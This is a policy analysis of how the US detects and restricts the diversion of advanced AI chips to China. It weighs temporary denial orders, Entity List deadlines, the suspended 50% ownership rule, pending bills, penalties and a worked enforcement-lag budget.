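Procurement records identify buyers by name. In its study of Chinese university and research contracts, C4ADS found restricted chips bundled into multimillion-dollar purchases through small, uncredentialed suppliers. It published its findings on 9 September 2026, about 7 to 14 months after the purchases, which took place between July 2025 and January 2026. For the diverted shipments it traced, which dated from 2023 to 2025, the delay was 8 to 44 months. The chips in the contracts must have entered China before the universities bought them, so the actual delay in detecting them was longer than 7 to 14 months.

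Part of this work could be automated. Tom's Hardware reports that some of the high-value shipments C4ADS examined had no weight, freight or insurance figures, and that their declared values were suspiciously round. Software could flag entries like these as soon as they appear. It could also flag companies whose imports grow unusually fast. Megaspeed, for example, emerged only in 2023 and had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by the end of 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS. Honest companies can grow quickly too, so a flag like this would justify sending an inspector but not listing the company.

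AI models can also provide public evidence of which chips were used to train them. A model starts with randomly generated numbers, and the way a chip generates them depends on its design. In November 2026 the American researcher Will Depue showed that traces of those numbers can survive training, according to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. He found signs of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, and his method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

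The traces identify the type of chip but not where it was or who supplied it. A Chinese developer could have rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia, and US rules did not specifically restrict such rentals until that same month. The method also works only on models whose developers publish their numbers, and developers who know about it can avoid leaving the traces.

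## Acting sooner once there is a warning

A missing reply from a chip or a sudden jump in a buyer's imports gives officials reason to suspect diversion, but sellers can keep shipping until a restriction applies to them. Officials could act sooner by pausing sales while they investigate, or by requiring permission for sales from the start. Either way, some honest companies will lose time or business because officials acted before they were sure.

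### Stopping sales while the investigation runs

BIS already has two measures that work faster than an Entity List entry. It can send a seller a letter saying that sales to a particular customer now need a licence. It can also issue a temporary denial order, which bars everyone from supplying a named company with goods covered by the US export regulations.

| Measure | Proof needed | Who decides | Whom it binds | How long it lasts |
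|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a seller | An unacceptable risk of diversion to a restricted use | BIS or the listing committee | The seller that receives it | Until BIS withdraws it |
| Temporary denial order | A need to prevent an imminent violation | BIS's head of enforcement | Everyone who deals with the named company | Up to 180 days, renewable |
| Entity List entry | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | A majority of the committee | Everyone who deals with the named company | Until the committee votes unanimously to remove it |

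Regulators can send a seller a letter halting certain shipments within weeks of a warning. In November 2024 the Commerce Department told TSMC to halt certain shipments, a month after a laboratory found the company's silicon in a Huawei processor. But a competitor that hasn't received a letter can take over the order, which is unfair to the seller that did. The buyer may also never learn why its supply stopped, so it has no chance to answer the suspicion. BIS could fix much of this by writing to every server maker at once. This is practical because there are few server makers, but there are too many resellers further down the chain to do the same for them.

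A temporary denial order has no such gap. BIS can show that a violation is likely because the earlier conduct was deliberate, covert and liable to happen again, even if it does not know when the next shipment will leave. It can issue the order without a vote by other departments and without hearing from the company first. In 2022 it used such orders against Russian airlines, including Aeroflot. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who makes a recommendation to the head of BIS, but its supply stops in the meantime.

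If BIS had issued an order against Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary in June 2025, when Nvidia stopped selling, and renewed it once in December, it would have been illegal to supply the more than $800 million of hardware that reportedly reached the subsidiary between October and February. It is uncertain whether BIS could have justified the order. Megaspeed says the June inspection found no violations, and deliveries to Malaysia were generally lawful then, so officials would have needed evidence that the chips were likely to go on to China.

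A temporary order works best when officials expect better evidence soon. BIS did something similar in the Supermicro-linked case, when it asked for a hold in August 2025 and inspected the servers in December. If an inspection clears the buyer, BIS can lift the order. If BIS does nothing, the order expires, whereas a mistaken Entity List entry stays in force until every department on the committee agrees to remove it.

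### Making the committee vote

According to BIS, the committee already has 30 days to vote on a proposed listing, but the period starts only when its chair, a Commerce official, circulates the proposal to the other departments. The rules set no deadline for circulating it. Other departments could therefore have formally proposed listing Megaspeed without the committee ever having to vote, if Commerce did not circulate the proposal.

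A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (2026), would remove that step. Any member could submit a proposal directly to the committee, which would have to vote within 30 days. The chair could add 15 days to gather more information, but only if the department that made the proposal agreed. A longer postponement would need unanimous consent. The chair would have one vote, like every other member, and could not override the result.

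The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text 44 to 0 on 22 April, according to WTFVote's *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (2026), so some of those details may have changed. Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a Senate version in June. No statute currently requires prompt action on proposals, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Introduces Legislation to Limit Chinese Communist Party Influence on American Technology* (2026). The current 30-day period comes from BIS's own regulations.

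A deadline speeds up the vote without improving the evidence. Members who have seen little of the file may vote no, or may vote yes to avoid being blamed later. Voting yes for that reason is more dangerous under the House bill as introduced, which would allow a listing if a company is merely "at risk of" acting against US interests, whereas the current regulation refers to a significant risk. The bill would also apply a presumption of denial to every licence application involving the company unless most of those who voted for the listing chose a milder policy.

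A department that lost the vote could still appeal to two higher committees and then to the President. The deadline would therefore help most when one department is holding up a listing that the others want, and much less when the White House wants to protect a trade truce.

#### The MEGA Act

Senator Pete Ricketts proposed the MEGA Act, a bill aimed at a single company, Megaspeed. It would immediately require licences for sales to Megaspeed, with a presumption of denial, and give Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). Ricketts promoted the bill on the Senate floor on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported. BIS listed Megaspeed four days later, which made the bill largely unnecessary. Ricketts then said that Commerce still had to explain why the listing took so long, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists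 Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The bill's order of events is worth copying, because the restriction comes first and the full decision follows within a month. But naming the company in a statute is a poor way to do this, because Congress has to learn about the buyer, draft a bill and pass it. Senator Tom Cotton had written to Commerce about Megaspeed 13 months before Ricketts spoke. A general law could apply the same sequence to any buyer that met a stated test, such as failing an end-use check. The California company ALX Solutions had failed such a check in Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026).

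The length of the deadline matters too. A separate Republican proposal would give the Treasury a year to add companies to one of its own lists of Chinese military-linked firms, according to IANS's *US bill seeks fast-track sanctions on China*. For chips, a year would use up the entire 12-month target for responding to a diversion, even without counting the time to detect it.

### Asking for permission first

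*From Reaction to Strategy*, a commentary from CSIS, where Koren and Spicher work, compares the current system to a game of "whack-a-mole" and proposes approving trusted parties instead of listing suspicious ones. Under this system, sellers would need certification, and digital waybills would replace paper shipping documents, which are easier to forge. Approved carriers would have to report to BIS any shipment that did not arrive within a set time.

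Under this arrangement, a newcomer has to show that it qualifies before it can get chips, so officials don't need to prove anything against a new front company to keep chips from it. However, the carriers' reports would mainly reveal goods that disappear before they reach the declared buyer. In the Supermicro-linked case, prosecutors allege that the servers reached Southeast Asia as declared and then went on to China. An approved carrier would have reported a successful delivery unless its reporting duty also covered the second journey.

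BIS already runs a small pre-approval program for trusted buyers, known as validated end-users. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve a buyer and a majority vote to remove one. A single department can therefore keep out a buyer it doubts, but it can't block a removal that the majority supports. The unanimity rule also lets one department block an honest buyer, which would hurt new companies with short records most.

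Requiring licences by destination is a cruder version of the same idea. Since November, local companies in five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, have needed a licence for advanced chips, regardless of what officials know about the company. Officials decide before the chips ship, so a refusal prevents the diversion altogether. If they approve the licence, they still have to check what the buyer does with the chips.

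Slow licensing hurts every buyer in the queue. In April, seven months before BIS added the new requirement, the Office of Representative Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) described a "historic backlog" in licence reviews. The bill would direct BIS to decide applications within 90 days. Even a 90-day wait is a seventh of the roughly 21 months that a hardware generation leads the market. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in the five countries, so a delay also gives them an advantage over local competitors.

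### The ownership rule

A listed company can set up a subsidiary under another name and keep buying until BIS finds it. On 29 September 2025, BIS tried to stop this by extending the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company they own at least 50% of. Exporters call this change the Affiliates Rule or the 50% Rule.

The rule adds together the stakes of listed owners, so a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another is covered, according to National Law Review. Coverage also extends through chains of subsidiaries. When several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest applies, even if the owner subject to it has a smaller stake, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

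The restriction requires proof only of ownership and applies from the day a subsidiary is formed, so its decision lag is zero. Koren and Spicher estimate that it covers about 20,000 companies in China alone. At its 2023 pace of 465 additions a year, BIS would have needed about 43 years to list that many by name.

The rule was in force for six weeks. At the Busan summit on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was due to last a year. On 24 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would be extended by two months, and on 9 November BIS extended the suspension to match.

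As of 5 December 2026, the rule is still suspended but has not been repealed or changed, and its requirements will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The truce runs out on the same date, so a further extension probably depends on the talks with Beijing. Crowell & Moring note that BIS could bring the rule back without further notice. Senate Democrats have urged the administration to restore suspended controls, warning that blacklisted companies can exploit the gap, according to Senator Catherine Cortez Masto's office (*Cortez Masto Calls for Trump Administration to Restore Export Controls*).

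The rule works better against a diversion network's second company than its first. It would not have stopped Megaspeed's early purchases, because neither Megaspeed nor its owner was on the list then. Now that BIS has listed both, the rule would cover any new subsidiary they set up. The rule does not extend from a listed subsidiary to its parent or sister companies, so BIS's listing of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex does not restrict Alibaba itself or its other subsidiaries.

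Owners who plan ahead can evade the rule fairly easily. If a listed company cuts its stake in a subsidiary from 51 to 49 percent, the subsidiary is no longer covered automatically, even if the listed company still appoints its board. A relative or employee can hold the shares.

Exporters and minority partners are the companies most at risk of unfair harm. An exporter that sells to a covered subsidiary is liable even if it didn't know who owned the buyer, though ignorance may reduce the penalty, according to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026). An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of the buyer, but not how much, must find out the share or apply for a licence. Ownership records in many countries are incomplete, so cautious exporters will probably refuse some lawful customers.

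### Rules that update themselves

Officials can shorten the rule lag by scheduling reviews of a rule in advance. If BIS had committed to reviewing its chip limits every six months after they took effect in November 2023, the first review would have come in May 2024, when the H20 was already on sale in China. BIS restricted the chip 11 months later, in April 2025. A prompt decision at the May 2024 review could have prevented most of the chip's sales in China.

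This kind of review needs technical data and sales figures but doesn't need evidence against any buyer. Tightening the limits mainly hurts designers that invested in a product based on the old ones. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on H20 inventory and orders after the April 2025 notice. With a published timetable, designers would at least know that a chip just below the limit might have only six months on the market.

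BIS could go further and tie the limit to the best chip on sale. A limit set at a tenth of that chip's performance score would have risen from about 1,600 with the H100 to about 5,400 with the B300. Gaming cards and other ordinary products would become exempt without a new rule each time. But China could also buy steadily faster chips, so a rising limit makes sense only if the purpose is to preserve a relative lead. A fixed limit is safer if the purpose is to limit weapons research.

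The listing committee already has to review regularly whether the names and addresses on the Entity List are accurate and whether to add affiliates. The regulation does not say how often, so setting a fixed interval would be a simple improvement.

BIS can also make restrictions effective on publication. Most federal agencies must take comments before they issue a rule and then wait before it applies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from both requirements, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The agency used the exemption for the Megaspeed listing and, with three days' notice, for the November remote-access rule. Moving this quickly leaves buyers almost no time to stockpile once a rule is announced.

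### Penalties, staff and host governments

David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February that penalties could start at "four times the value of the unlawful transaction", Mangalorean reported. The current maximum civil fine for a large transaction is twice its value.

Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a gross profit of 50% to 100% of the purchase price. Epoch AI's median assumption is that a quarter of diversion is detected. If every one of those cases ended in the maximum fine, the expected fine would be half the purchase price today, and Peters's proposal would raise it to the full price, enough to cancel the profit even at the top of that range.

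In practice, fines deter less than that. Many discovered cases never end in a fine, a penalty may arrive five years after the sale, and a shell company in another country may have no assets to collect. Larger penalties are more likely to influence server makers and distributors, which have assets in the United States and can refuse a suspicious order. Peters also warned against discouraging companies from reporting their own violations. A company that finds a prohibited sale in its records might keep quiet if the fine were four times the sale's value, which would lengthen the detection lag.

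More staff would shorten the steps before the committee's decision. Congress has approved a 23 percent increase in BIS's budget for fiscal 2026, including several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster. The *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a House bill from Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, would post more export control officers abroad. She offered it again in 2026 as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*. Ten more officers working at the current pace could carry out nearly 1,500 extra checks a year, but the gain would take a year or more because new officers need training and the host country's agreement.

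Host governments can act on chips already in a data centre, which BIS cannot easily do from Washington. After the November listing, Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. While an Entity List entry stops new supplies, losing a host can take a listed company's existing chips out of use. It can also cut off the company's lawful customers, who may not know that officials suspect their provider.

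Malaysia acted after the United States had decided, so its help did not shorten the decision lag. Singapore helped earlier, when its police took part in the June 2025 inspection. An agreement to share customs records and carry out inspections within a few weeks of a request would save more time than help that comes after a listing. In return, both governments would reasonably want to see the American evidence, which may be classified.

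### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act addresses a different decision, whether officials may license powerful chips for China at all. It would block Nvidia and other designers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January. As introduced in the House, it would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block one by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a licence the White House wanted.

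Senator Tim Scott cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence bill on 3 December, along with the Chip Security Act, Eastland reported, but Congress must still pass the defence bill and the President must sign it. President Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, which makes a veto over this provision less likely.

If the law takes effect this month, the block will last until at least June 2028. By then Rubin will have led the market for about 21 months, and its successor may be arriving. The Act requires no evidence about individual buyers, and the block would stop the administration from licensing the chips that smugglers now have to divert. But the Act would do little to shorten the decision lag for a company in Singapore or Bangkok, and buyers in China who lose hope of a licence may pay more for smuggled chips.

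### What early action can cost

Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous". The listing may have been lawful even if Apex never diverted a chip, because the committee can act on a significant risk. Fakti.bg points out that a listing does not prove a crime. The Justice Department has not charged Megaspeed.

To get off the list, Apex needs a unanimous vote from the committee that listed it, and it has no further administrative appeal. It would have to show that something is unlikely to happen, which is harder than showing that it never happened. At the start of Donald Trump's first presidency, the lawyer Doug Jacobson was asking Commerce to release a Singaporean client that was "in limbo" because of the list, according to The Wire China.

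How much proof officials should require depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a buyer is diverting chips, H the harm prevented by stopping a diverter for a month, and C the harm done by stopping an honest buyer for a month. Stopping the buyer is worthwhile when the expected benefit, p × H, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − p) × C, which happens when p is greater than C/(C + H).

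If missing a diversion does three times as much harm as restricting an honest buyer, officials should act once they think there is a 25 percent chance of diversion. If the two harms are equal, they should wait for 50 percent. A temporary order does fairly little harm to an honest buyer, whose chips arrive a few months late. A listing can make a company lose lenders and customers for years, so it should require more evidence. Nobody has measured either harm for chips, and officials who fear public blame for missing a smuggler may underestimate the harm to honest buyers.

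Lost sales are another cost. In the three months to October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China and the surrounding region, about 2 percent of its revenue. Tighter limits on direct sales to China would therefore hurt Nvidia much less than they once would have. Delays in Southeast Asia could matter more, because legitimate data centres there buy the newest products. A company that needs computing power by a certain date might choose another supplier or not build the data centre.

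China retaliated against the ownership rule, which covered thousands of companies at once, and its control over rare earths was enough to get the rule suspended. Narrower measures may carry less risk of retaliation. BIS listed Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary while the truce was still in force, and a confidential letter to a seller gives Beijing less to respond to in public. The risk of retaliation is also a reason to adopt rules that apply without further decisions, since the two governments can bargain over each new decision.

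CSIS attributes allied governments' caution to a fear that copying one American control will create an expectation that they copy the next. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extends its own rules to their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion with the MATCH Act*. The threat may speed up an agreement, but it could also make allies less willing to help with inspections and customs records.

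#### Would it be easier to control the machines?

CSIS argues that enforcement should focus on the equipment used to make chips. Nvidia shipped more than a million leading chips in 2023, each worth about $40,000. One freight box holds 609 of them, worth about $24 million in total. ASML, a Dutch company, sold only 53 of its most advanced lithography machines that year. Each cost $350 million, filled 13 truck-sized containers and needed the maker's support after the sale. CSIS concludes that chip controls can at best raise China's costs in the short run, and that the long-term aim should be to stop China from making advanced chips at scale.

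The comparison is persuasive about smuggling, since 13 containers of machinery are harder to hide than a box of processors. The MATCH Act follows the same logic. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of its sponsors, says that Beijing "easily bypasses" restrictions on named companies by using front companies (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). The bill would control exports of certain machines to all of China and automatically cover the subsidiaries of five Chinese chipmakers. Scott also cleared it for the defence bill, after negotiators softened a ban on servicing existing machines.

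But controls on chipmaking machines affect what Chinese factories can produce several years from now. Smuggled chips may already supply about a third of China's AI computing power, and a lithography rule would not remove any of it. Smaller machines and parts can also reach restricted buyers. Applied Materials paid $252 million to settle a case over equipment shipments, almost five years after the shipments began. A faster response would help with both chip and equipment controls.

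### A worked lag budget

A lag budget shows how much of the time between the first diverted shipment and a binding restriction each step takes. The example below uses a hypothetical enforcement lag of 24 months, the first 10 of which pass before anyone in government becomes suspicious.

In the "deadlines" package, BIS opens a case within a month and suppliers have 30 days to hand over their records. Extra officers finish the inspection in two months, and the committee votes within 30 days of a proposal without waiting for prosecutors. The "alerts and temporary order" package adds location alerts, which cut the detection lag to three months. BIS issues a temporary denial order as soon as it has studied the suppliers' records, before the inspection.

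| Step | Today | Deadlines | Alerts and temporary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diverted shipment to suspicion | 10 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| Opening a case | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Getting suppliers' records | 3 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Inspection and recording the result | 3 months | 2 months | After the order |
| Waiting for prosecutors | 2 months | None | After the order |
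| Decision and publication | 4 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Enforcement lag | 24 months | 15 months | 6 months |

The deadlines save nine months but still miss the 12-month target, because detection alone takes 10 months. Adding a temporary order without better detection results in a lag of 13 months, and adding location alerts to today's procedures results in 17. Combining alerts with the deadlines cuts the lag to eight months, even without a temporary order.

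How much diversion a faster response prevents depends on how the channel grows. A channel that starts at 1,000 H100-equivalents a month and doubles every nine months would carry about 69,500 in 24 months, 28,200 in 15 and 7,600 in six. The deadlines (15 months) therefore prevent 59 percent of the diversion, and the second package (six months) prevents 89 percent. For a steady channel, the figures are 37.5 and 75 percent. All these figures assume that a restriction stops the channel completely and that the buyer does not find another route.

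The last step, cutting the delay from eight months to six, has the greatest drawbacks. Suppose alerts and records point to 20 buyers in a year, and five of them are diverting chips. Temporary orders would stop about 3,400 more H100-equivalents per diverting buyer than waiting for the inspection and the vote, or roughly 17,000 in all. They would also cut off 15 honest buyers for the two months that each inspection takes. With better records, officials might exclude half of those 15, which would make the orders much easier to defend.

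The budget also assumes that officials want to act. If Commerce were unwilling to move against a particular buyer for a year, today's 24 months would become 36. Under the deadlines package, the other departments could force a vote and still list the buyer in month 15, provided they had a majority and the President did not side with Commerce. A temporary denial order would not help, because only Commerce can issue one. The other departments would still need the vote, which could come in month eight with early alerts.
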